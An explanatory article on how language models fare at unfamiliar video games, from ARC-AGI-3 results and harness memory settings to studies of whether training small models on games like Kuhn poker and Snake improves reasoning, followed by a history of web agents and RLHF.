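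Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. They also tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Models are too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused the game every second to let the model plan its next moves. The model could keep notes in a scratchpad.

The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score, and the leading models scored under 10% of the human average on most of the games. On 30–40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. They reached 10–30% of it on most of the others and beat the median player on a handful of easy games.

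The choice of average also affects the overall score. Ying and colleagues used the geometric mean, which is much more sensitive to very low scores, and counted anything below 1% as 1%. If a model scores 27% on 65 games and 1% on the other 35, its ordinary average is 17.9%, but its geometric mean is 8.5%. The model is far below human play by either measure, but a geometric mean of 8.5% does not mean that it is twelve times worse at every game.

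Slow reactions do not seem to explain the gap between the models and people, since the researchers found about the same gap in games that need little timing, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy. The models did worst on games that demand memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar world works. They came close to people mainly on games that rely heavily on one ability, and their performance fell sharply when a game combined several. With the pauses, many models also took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game.

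The study is limited because two minutes is very little time to learn anything, and because its 100 games are mostly casual ones with keyboard controls and an automatic score. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the games cover only a small part of what people enjoy playing, and that few yet test long stories or complex social reasoning.

Language models can struggle even when games are presented as text. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) describes a test that turns more than 100 arcade-style games into structured text and gives the model no simulator to consult. The models still made spatial errors and applied the rules inconsistently. Julian Togelius of New York University, one of the test's developers, was blunter in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

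### The argument that coding is a game too

Togelius, a longtime supporter of games research, co-wrote the 2011 paper on measuring intelligence through games and made the case for games again in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016). In a 2026 position paper, he, Georgios Yannakakis and Sam Earle argue that the field has drawn the wrong lesson from its successes. Programs have mastered many individual games, but no system can learn an arbitrary new game in about the time a person would.

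NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* bases its conclusion on a review of the available methods. Reinforcement learning produces specialists, and just changing the colours or moving objects on the screen can make a trained agent useless. Tree search is more general because it can work in a game without prior training, but it needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games and the real world don't provide. Language models have broad knowledge, but it comes from text rather than from long sequences of situations and actions. When one does finish a famous game, it usually relies on software that people wrote for that game to interpret the screen, manage memory and carry out moves.

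Togelius and his co-authors argue that the models' skill at writing software tells us little about how they would handle an unfamiliar game, even though writing good software looks harder than playing most video games. They regard coding as one more game the models have mastered. It has unusually clear rules and goals, and a programmer finds out at once whether the code runs and passes its tests. Models have also trained on vast amounts of code.

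This fits the five features fairly well. Programming with tests has fixed rules, cheap repetition, and at least a partial automatic score. ARC Prize's technical paper makes almost the same point without the comparison to games. It says today's reasoning models can automate a domain if their training covers the relevant knowledge and something can check the answers exactly. But "well-defined goals" fits programming less well, because much of a software engineer's job is finding out what the customer wants.

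The position paper proposes testing whether an agent can play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, with no earlier training on them and no more playing time than a person needs. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the verdict that a language model faces "almost certain failure" in a game it has not seen. According to the article, an agent that learns through a form of artificial curiosity may need four million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while people usually work out new mechanics in under ten hours.

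That comparison favors machines more than one might expect, given that MuZero needed more than ten years of play for each Atari game. The larger difficulty is that a person carries some of what they learned in those ten hours into the next game, while the agent generally starts again. According to NYU's account, the paper also concludes that a system that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. Coding agents were already a counterexample to the broadest version of this claim, since in March 2026 they scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 while people were using them for real work every day.

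### From under one per cent to near saturation

The spring results on ARC-AGI-3 fitted the pessimistic view, but scores have since risen. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post by ddxgz, relays ARC Prize's scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

ARC Prize credited Opus 5 with better reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model translated some puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. It solved five games that no earlier model had solved, four of them at least as efficiently as people.

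Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 could have come from training on similar puzzles, since it was the first Anthropic model developed after the benchmark's format became public. Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained it this way. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, and only tied with two other models. It worked out the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game with a more unusual mix of rules.

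ARC Prize had described this danger itself. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a test, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until little in the real test is new to the model. Keeping the games secret doesn't prevent this kind of practice. The foundation believes that something like it happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle from one of those tests, Gemini 3 referred to the colours by the test's own numbering, which the prompt had not mentioned.

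GPT-6 Astra came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one memory setup and 99.9% on the same games with another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, so any other reasoning is lost by the next move. A model with excellent notes can still make progress, but it may lose its reasons for ruling something out. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. When a session grows too long, it condenses the earlier part, a step called compaction. Astra's run with the Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

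OpenAI had complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With retained reasoning and compaction enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the overall result as 38.3%. It also reports Chollet's reply that he rejects harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge about it, but accepts general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3.

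| Model | Notes only | Reasoning retained, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Sol's 38.3% is OpenAI's own claim. It is nearly five times Sol's 7.8%, but OpenAI's title says "tripled", so the two scores may not come from the same set of games. Even so, memory made a large difference to both models, and Astra with only its notes did better than Sol with the fuller memory.

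The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only half right. The last 37 points came from the harness, but unlike Duke's, it contained no strategy for the games, and it didn't bring Sol anywhere near 99.9%. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, which is a reason not to rely on the last decimal place.

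The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, because ARC Prize can run them all in the same way. The 99.9% score is more informative about whether an existing system can learn these games, since people also remember their own reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably in the higher-scoring run. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Kamradt says the model has effectively reached human parity on this test.

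### How the position paper looks now

The claim of "almost certain failure" no longer holds for every kind of unseen game. ARC-AGI-3's private games were new and came without instructions, and Astra solved nearly all of them on a first encounter. Training on similar puzzles might explain part of this. The Witness result is a reason to take that possibility seriously for Opus 5, but there is no comparable evidence either way for Astra. Even if OpenAI trained Astra on imitations, it would still have generalised to games whose designers had worked hard to make them different, which is more than the CoinRun agents managed with thousands of levels of one game.

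The prediction that progress would require a new kind of system has also fared badly so far. According to NYU's account, general game playing would probably demand entirely new architectures and ways of learning. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, told Push to Talk he thought that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate ARC-AGI-3, and that money and computing power would not be enough. But OpenAI describes Astra as the result of long work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, all familiar parts of how recent models are built.

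But the paper's main claim was about arbitrary games, and ARC-AGI-3 is a narrow sample of those. Its games advance only when the player acts, have at most a handful of controls, and were designed for people to finish within about 20 minutes each. A commercial game may take 40 hours, run in real time and require the player to follow a story. In Popular Science's example, the western *Red Dead Redemption*, it isn't obvious what winning would mean. Astra's efficiency is also measured in actions, not time or money. The successful run cost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $350 per game.

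AI GameStore would be a more direct check, because its games come from the same stores that the position paper names, and many of them run in real time. Ying and colleagues tested seven models on it, but none of those that later did well on ARC-AGI-3. If Astra scored near the human median on AI GameStore, the claim would be mostly refuted for short games. A score of 15% would suggest that its ARC-AGI-3 result might mainly reflect skill at one genre. Donkers said that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a system had general intelligence, only that this test could no longer rule it out.

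The argument about coding may need the most revision. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Opus 5 did something similar with algebra. Both methods closely resemble programming. If practice at code helped these models work out the rules of new games, then coding was more than another game they had mastered in isolation. ARC Prize's results can't confirm this, because they don't include a version of Astra trained without code.

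## Language models trained on games and tested on other tasks

ARC Prize's results left open whether practice at code had helped models with unfamiliar games. It is easier to study the reverse, whether practice at games helps models with other tasks. A researcher can train a small language model only on games and compare its scores on mathematics or logic tests before and after. Several groups have done this since June 2025, and most found gains. But a gain could come from the game, from extra practice at writing out an argument, or from copying a stronger model's answers, so comparisons that separate these causes matter more than the size of the gain.

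### One model on both sides of the table

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used three small text games. One was tic-tac-toe. Another was Kuhn poker, in which each player pays one chip, gets one of three cards (a jack, a queen or a king) and can bet one more chip. In the third, a simple negotiation, two players trade resources to which each attaches private values. All three end in a win, a loss or a draw, so they are zero-sum. Training works as follows:

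1. A program picks a game and tells the model the position and which player it is. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move.
2. The program carries out the move and shows the new position to the same model, which now plays the other side. This continues until the game ends.
3. The winning side gets a reward R of +1 and the losing side gets −1. A draw gives both sides 0.
4. The program subtracts a baseline b, a running average of what that role has earned in that game so far. The difference, A, is called the advantage.
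5. If A is positive, training makes everything the model wrote in that role more probable, including the reasoning. If A is negative, training makes it less probable.

The formulas for the baseline and the advantage are

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and A = R − b

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes.

The separate baseline for each role corrects for unfair starting positions. If the first player in tic-tac-toe earns 0.4 on average and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, who has a harder time winning. With a single baseline for both roles, either win would count as 1, because the two sides' rewards always average to zero.

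When Liu and colleagues removed this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it answered with only a move, such as "bet". Its average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

The table gives average scores on eight tests for five models. Six tests cover mathematics, one covers graduate-level science and one covers many academic subjects. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 game records produced by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

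| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation on average for every model, but the large gains were all in "base" models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had that training, gained only 2.0 points. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length about problems with checkable answers, gained 1.4 points.

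Self-play on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, was also enough for most of the gain. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score in mathematics and science by 9.4 points, to 43.4, compared with 10.5 points from training on all three games.

### Does the opponent matter?

Liu and colleagues also trained the model on the same games against other opponents instead of a copy of itself. Training against an opponent that moved at random collapsed and did not improve the model. Against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model improved at first and then levelled off, and it gained less on the reasoning tests than it did with self-play.

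The model trained against Gemini increased its win rate against that opponent from 0% at training step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. During self-play, the win rate against a version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. The researchers conclude that the model trained against Gemini had learned to exploit a fixed opponent's habits. Its rising win rate could equally mean that it was becoming a better player, so the smaller gains on the reasoning tests are better evidence for their conclusion.

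Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, found a sharper contrast using the model Qwen3-4B. A copy trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert scored 88.0 at that game when moving first, compared with 75.3 for a copy trained by self-play. But it scored lower on a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, 34.9 to 50.5. Another copy, trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, kept most of its poker skill but scored zero on all five other games, while the self-play version scored above zero on each. These zeros suggest that the copy no longer produced usable moves in those games.

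So when a model trains by competing, a matched opponent seems to protect its wider skills. But training can still collapse, as it did without separate baselines. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's writing incoherent. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reproduces what a Llama 3.1 8B model wrote about chess after training with sparse rewards, which give feedback only rarely. The text starts like casual commentary on a game and soon becomes a string of unrelated words, including "kidney", "Denver" and "Thanksgiving".

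*ChessArena* (2025) describes a more cautious way to train a small model on chess. The model first imitated conversations about the rules and tactics, and then imitated filtered records of games before training with reinforcement learning. AlphaStar's training also began with imitation.

### An independent rerun

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, reran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got a much smaller improvement than Liu and colleagues had reported. The average score on the same eight tests rose by 4.4 points, from 33.1 to 37.5, compared with 10.5 points in the original report. Half of the gain came from one test, Minerva Math, and the score on another, AMC-23, fell from 50% to 45%.

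The two results aren't strictly comparable. Feng and colleagues trained on two graphics processors and Liu and colleagues on eight, and their scores for the untrained model differ on several tests. Some of the tests are also very small. AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Still, the rerun is a reason to treat 10.5 points as the upper end of the gain from training on these three games.

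The aim of Stratagem was to improve on SPIRAL. Feng and colleagues point out that a win rewards "King beats Queen" just as much as "list the cases and compute the expected value", although only the second idea is useful outside poker. They therefore had GPT-4 read the game records and give two marks. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops over the course of the game. The new advantage is

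A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Suppose the original advantage is 1. If the model won using only general poker knowledge and its reasoning didn't develop, φ and ψ are both 0 and it learns nothing from the win. If both are 1, the advantage becomes 1.2.

With this change, the average on the eight tests rose to 43.3, a gain of 10.3 points over the untrained model. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers to six.

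But this is weaker evidence for games than it may seem. GPT-4 was told to consider whether the reasoning would apply to fields like mathematics and coding, and was given expected value and Bayes' theorem as examples of what deserves a high mark. The trained model therefore earned part of its reward for reasoning in a mathematical style, whatever happened in the game. Two other language models mostly agreed with GPT-4's marks, so the marks aren't just one model's quirks, but they are still judgements from outside the game. The better scores suggest that winning and losing alone are a rather crude way to tell which reasoning is worth keeping.

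### Training without a contest

Yuan and colleagues included Hanabi, a cooperative game, to test whether games must be competitive to improve a model's performance on other tasks. They started with a version of Qwen3-4B that could already reason at length, and tested it on seven sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The model averaged 60.7 before training on games. It averaged 62.1 after training on Hanabi, compared with 61.4 after poker, 63.5 after tic-tac-toe and 62.8 after all three. The cooperative game therefore helped about as much as the competitive ones, but all the gains were small.

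Even these gains may overstate what the model learned from games. For the model trained on all three games, most of the improvement came from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where its score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. Its score on the science questions fell from 39.4% to 34.9%. The untrained model scored 80.7% on the same algebra problems when several copies debated the answers. Debate can catch some errors but is unlikely to double a model's knowledge of algebra, so the untrained model's low score when working alone probably reflects something else, such as answers in the wrong format.

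The researchers were mainly interested in how the model would work with others. In one set-up, copies of the model argued for different answers in front of a judge, and in another they cooperated on a solution. Training on all three games raised the average score from 72.5 to 76.0 in the debates and from 79.1 to 82.2 in the cooperative set-up. Yuan and colleagues argue that competitive games helped with debate and cooperative games with teamwork. The evidence for this is weak, because the model trained only on poker, a competitive game, and the one trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game, both scored 81.5 in the cooperative set-up.

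The games may still have taught the models something about dealing with others. The researchers sorted the failed debates on the science questions by cause. Failures in which a copy ignored the others or drifted from the task fell by 11.5 percentage points, while problems such as bad formatting or repetition fell by about 7 points.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on the video game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects, without any live play. In Snake, the model saw positions from games that a separate program had played, and had to name the best and worst next moves. In the puzzle, it had to decide whether an object had been rotated by 90° or 180°. Both tasks had fixed rules and a program scored every answer, but the model never faced an opponent that improved along with it.

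Training on Snake raised the average over three groups of picture-based tests from 49.1 to 62.3. The gains were very uneven:

| Group of tests | Before | After Snake |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and arithmetic with pictures of objects | 54.9 | 82.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 |
| Mathematics | 47.7 | 49.4 |

The largest gains were on tests that, like Snake, require a model to keep track of objects in space. Performance on general mathematics hardly improved. The training on rotated objects likewise helped most with questions about angles and lengths.

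When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves with random ones, the average was 49.4, almost the same as before training. When they trained the model to imitate the correct answers instead of using reinforcement learning, the average fell to 47.2. The instructions also contained hints written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Without these hints the average was 59.5, so some of the mathematics came in through the instructions, but most of the gain remained.

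Their claim that training on games beats training on mathematics is less convincing. The model trained on both games averaged 57.1% in geometry, while MM-Eureka, a version of the same model trained on mathematics, averaged 28.4%. But that average is low because MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, almost certainly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. The untrained model scored 45.6% on that test. On the other test, MM-Eureka scored 53.1% and the model trained on games scored 51.0%.

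### How much came from imitation?

In the experiments described so far, models that practised reasoning on games got better at reasoning tests, but the experiments didn't test whether practising on something else would have helped as much. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison and also tested whether more games would help.

The researchers had GPT-5 invent more games. It wrote the rules and code within three templates, one for each of SPIRAL's games. The code that assigns rewards was fixed, so a badly written game couldn't corrupt the score. Qwen3-32B then programmed each game from its description without seeing GPT-5's code. If the two versions ever produced different outcomes in the test games, the researchers discarded the game. This left 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three make 29 "families". Larger boards, altered rules and different ways of writing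 down a position brought the total to 336 variants.

In the first stage of training, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its moves and written reasoning, a process called distillation. In the second stage, the smaller model improved by self-play. For comparison, the researchers also distilled from SPIRAL's three games alone and from Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems that weren't games, using the same amount of text each time. The table gives averages over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic, and keeping track of objects and positions.

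| Model | Before | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | 29 families | 29 families, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total, of which 17.0 (88%) came from imitating a teacher and 2.4 from self-play. Imitating the same teacher's reasoning about non-game problems gained it 15.3 points, only 1.7 fewer than imitating the teacher on the 29 families of games.

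Self-play could still add more than 2.4 points in other settings. Here it followed imitation, which had already produced the easier gains, whereas in SPIRAL it started from an untrained model. However, the small gains from self-play may be slightly overstated, because Li and colleagues evaluated every distilled model at the end of its training but apparently reported the best self-play scores from several points during training.

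The self-play gain also depended on a technical improvement. With hundreds of variants, a model plays each one too rarely for SPIRAL's running average to be reliable. Li and colleagues instead calculated the baseline as

b = (n × ȳ + κ × m) / (n + κ)

Here ȳ is the average reward from n other recent plays of the same game in the same role, and m is a prediction based on past results with similar rules and board sizes. The constant κ, set to 4, controls how much the prediction counts. If four other plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. They also subtracted an estimate of how good the current position was. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 2.4 points with this method, but by only 0.2 with SPIRAL's.

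When the researchers removed the teacher's reasoning from the training data but kept the games and chosen moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell from 45.5 to 28.8. Some of that fall may have little to do with games, because training on moves alone teaches a model to answer immediately, which hurts it on a mathematics test. Still, the result rules out the idea that good moves alone produce the benefit.

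Mistral-Nemo gives the clearest negative result. It gained 10.6 points from training on non-game problems and less than half as much from training on the 29 game families. Training on SPIRAL's three games made it slightly worse. Its starting score doesn't explain why games helped it so little. Li and colleagues call it the weakest of the four models, but it started only 2.4 points behind Qwen3-4B-Base.

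The games had some advantages that don't show in the average. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 in mathematics after distillation from games and 40.6 after distillation from the non-game problems, even though 43% of the non-game material was mathematics competition problems and the researchers kept only solutions that matched a known answer. Li and colleagues note that many of the new games involve arithmetic, such as adding up the values of a hand of cards. This could explain why the new games led to a higher mathematics score than SPIRAL's games, which led to 39.6. It is less clear why they also led to a higher score than actual mathematics problems.

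Training on more families of games helped more than training on more recordings of the same games. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23, and the largest increase came between four and eight. Training on four families produced 13.6 of the 18.0 points gained with 23, so most of the benefit didn't require a large collection. With all 29 families, the average stopped rising after about 1,000 recorded games. The CoinRun agents also benefited from variety.

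During distillation, the games gave a stronger model something to reason about, and the small model learned from that reasoning. This required a teacher that could already reason well, but the small model didn't need three of the five features of structure for most of its improvement. It had no matched opponent, it got no reward from an automatic score for winning, and it learned from so few games that easy repetition hardly mattered. Exact rules were still useful, because they let a program generate new games and check them without human help.

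### New ability, or the release of old ability?

After self-play on SPIRAL's three games, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.5 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 11.3 points higher on the test that covers many academic subjects. Playing games such as Kuhn poker couldn't have taught the model chemistry or physics, so it must already have had the facts it needed for the extra correct answers. At least on these tests, training improved how the model used its knowledge.

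SPIRAL's results on other games suggest how large this effect can be. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on Pig Dice, a simple dice game it hadn't trained on. It beat Gemini-2.0-Flash in 0.2% of games before self-play and 97.6% after self-play on tic-tac-toe alone. But an instruction-tuned model with none of SPIRAL's training also won 97.6%, so the gain is weak evidence of transfer from tic-tac-toe. The base model probably couldn't follow the game's instructions, and any training that fixed this would have helped a great deal. Over six games, the base model won 18.7% on average, the instruction-tuned model 57.6% and the model trained on all three of SPIRAL's games 59.5%.

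There is evidence that not all of the gains come from learning to follow instructions. Other researchers had found that even random rewards can raise a language model's mathematics scores, apparently by making it use existing habits more often. But random labels barely helped the model trained on Snake, and random opponents didn't help in SPIRAL, so the content of the training evidently mattered. The DeepSeek model's results are also hard to explain if games only teach a model to follow instructions, because it could already reason at length and still gained a little from self-play, while imitation made it worse.

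Liu and colleagues believe the games taught general habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 look for three such habits in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions from the model they trained. Late in training, that model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because fewer mathematics problems call for it. These habits became more common as the test scores rose, but this doesn't prove they caused the rise.

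It also doesn't prove that the habits were new. Working case by case is a standard method in the textbooks and worked solutions that language models learn from during pretraining. The games most likely made Qwen3-4B-Base use this method more often. That would fit the pattern across models, since those that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length had less unused ability for the games to bring out. The model still improved for its users, but the skills behind the improvement would have come mostly from human text. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds ability in general, not only when models train on games.

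### Chess lessons for children

Psychologists have also studied whether learning games improves people's other abilities. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons in schools and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, with 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading. But hardly any of these studies had an active control group, which does another new and enjoyable activity, so the children may have benefited from the novelty or the attention. In 2017, Sala and Gobet published two experiments that included such a group. In the larger, with 233 children, those who had 25 hours of chess did not do significantly better at mathematical problems than those who had learned checkers or had only their usual lessons. The smaller, with 52 children, used Go instead of checkers and also found no significant difference. A 2019 review by Sala, Gobet and others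 combined earlier analyses of chess, music, video games and memory training. After correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated that the average benefit for unrelated abilities was zero. The non-game problems in GameSmith serve a similar purpose to the checkers lessons, and they too account for most, but not all, of the apparent benefit.

### Beyond questions with one right answer

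Most of the tests in these experiments are sets of mathematics, logic or knowledge questions with one correct answer. A program can mark them, which is convenient but also makes them more like games than much of the work people give to agents. An agent that improves at algebra might also get better at handling a customer's complaint, but this needs to be tested separately.

Feng and colleagues came somewhat closer with HumanEval, a set of small programming problems in which the model reads a description of a function and must write code that passes the tests. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 67.9% of the problems before training, 77.4% after SPIRAL's method and 77.9% after Stratagem's. The result is encouraging because none of the three games involves code. But the model writes each function in one go from a clear description, and doesn't have to find its way around a large program.

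Xie and colleagues did test their model on tasks that require a long series of actions, but these were also games. They had it play seven Atari games that it hadn't trained on. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, and 700 of the 998 additional points came from Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, its score fell from 9 to 0.

Yuan and colleagues suggest simulated software engineering and collaborative research as future training environments. A simpler next step would be to give the same browsing or programming tasks to one of their game-trained models, which are public, and to the original Qwen3-4B. Testing a third model, trained for as long on non-game problems, would show whether any improvement came from the games.

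## How today's general agents were trained

The models in those game experiments were small, and researchers built them to answer a scientific question. The agents people use for coding and office work went through longer training, which companies describe only in part. Their descriptions still show at which steps the five features of structure came in. Researchers also tried early on to train computer-using agents by reinforcement learning, before they had capable language models, and failed.

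### Universe and World of Bits

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, software that let an agent use games, websites and other programs as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the goal was a single agent that could carry its experience from task to task and quickly master unfamiliar ones. Jack Clark, who worked on the release, suggested in *Issue 19* of his newsletter (2016) that environments and computing power were replacing fixed datasets as AI's strategic battleground.

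OpenAI put a lot of work into giving these environments structure. In many Flash games, a neural network read the score off the screen and passed it to the agent as a reward, although only 100 of the 1,000 games had a reward at launch. The environments also included 80 small browser exercises, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. The agent practised booking flights on stored copies of websites so that it wouldn't book real flights.

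*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to questions about real websites. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and recorded how they found the answers with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers stored the web traffic from these sessions, which gave the agent an unchanging offline copy of the sites to practise on. World of Bits therefore had automatic scoring, easy repetition and a fairly good substitute for fixed rules, so a lack of structure can't be the main reason this work stalled.

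A Universe agent learned a speeded-up version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21, while people playing at that speed reached only −11. But on some browser tasks, agents rarely earned any reward through reinforcement learning, so OpenAI had to train them to imitate human demonstrations instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes the World of Bits paper's conclusion that the gap between agents and humans "remains large".

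*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) points out that when an agent books a flight or replies to an email, one mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions. If a booking takes ten correct clicks in a row and the agent picks each one at random from 20 things on the page, it succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that already understands web pages well enough to make the right click 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on.

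One exception was the agent in *Learning to Navigate the Web*, which reached a 100% success rate on several difficult World of Bits tasks without human demonstrations or a large language model. It handled forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions, after practising on smaller instructions that another part of the system generated. So an agent could learn a narrow web task from scratch if something broke the task into easier ones, as the milestones did for Dreamer in Minecraft. Learning a narrow task this way is still far from being able to use a website the agent has never seen.

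Karpathy, who worked on both projects, told Patel that they came far too early because the language model has to come first. OpenAI later returned to the idea. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and make spreadsheets. Its computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2".

Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, gives a slightly different explanation in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. He credits scale, and guesses that the computing power used for training had grown roughly 100,000-fold since 2017. But he adds that the model had to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning could begin, and that getting it to that point took his team two or perhaps three years. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody has repeated World of Bits from scratch with 100,000 times the computing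 power. In the booking example, a random agent that could make a million attempts in 2017 could now make 100 billion, but it would still have only about a 1% chance of succeeding even once. Getting the model to complete basic tasks first therefore seems to matter more than scale alone.

### Human text, then human preferences

The recipe that succeeded has four main parts: pretraining, learning from human preferences, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and practice in software and web environments. Developers mix and repeat these steps and often add a stage in which the model imitates worked examples.

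Models learned what a booking form is during pretraining, before any of them clicked on one. But a pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may write more questions instead of answering, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

Learning from preferences turns such a model into an assistant. People compare two answers and choose the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

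P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A person is expected to choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 95% of the time if it scores 3 points higher. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly on games. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using people's comparisons of short video clips. One simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written a program to recognise a good one. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, after training it to imitate answers written by people. Human raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion adjustable numbers and GPT-3 had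 175 billion.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needed very little structure. It had no opponent and no list of permitted answers, and its score was a prediction of human judgement. It made models much more useful, but raters can only reward what looks good to them, and checking a long proof or a large program takes far more time and skill than judging which of two replies is more polite.

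### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how far a model could go when a program checked its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that started from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without any worked solutions to imitate. Each training step used 32 questions, and for each question:

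1. The model writes 16 answers, including its reasoning.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r. For mathematics, it compares the final result with the known one. For code, it runs tests. There is also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.
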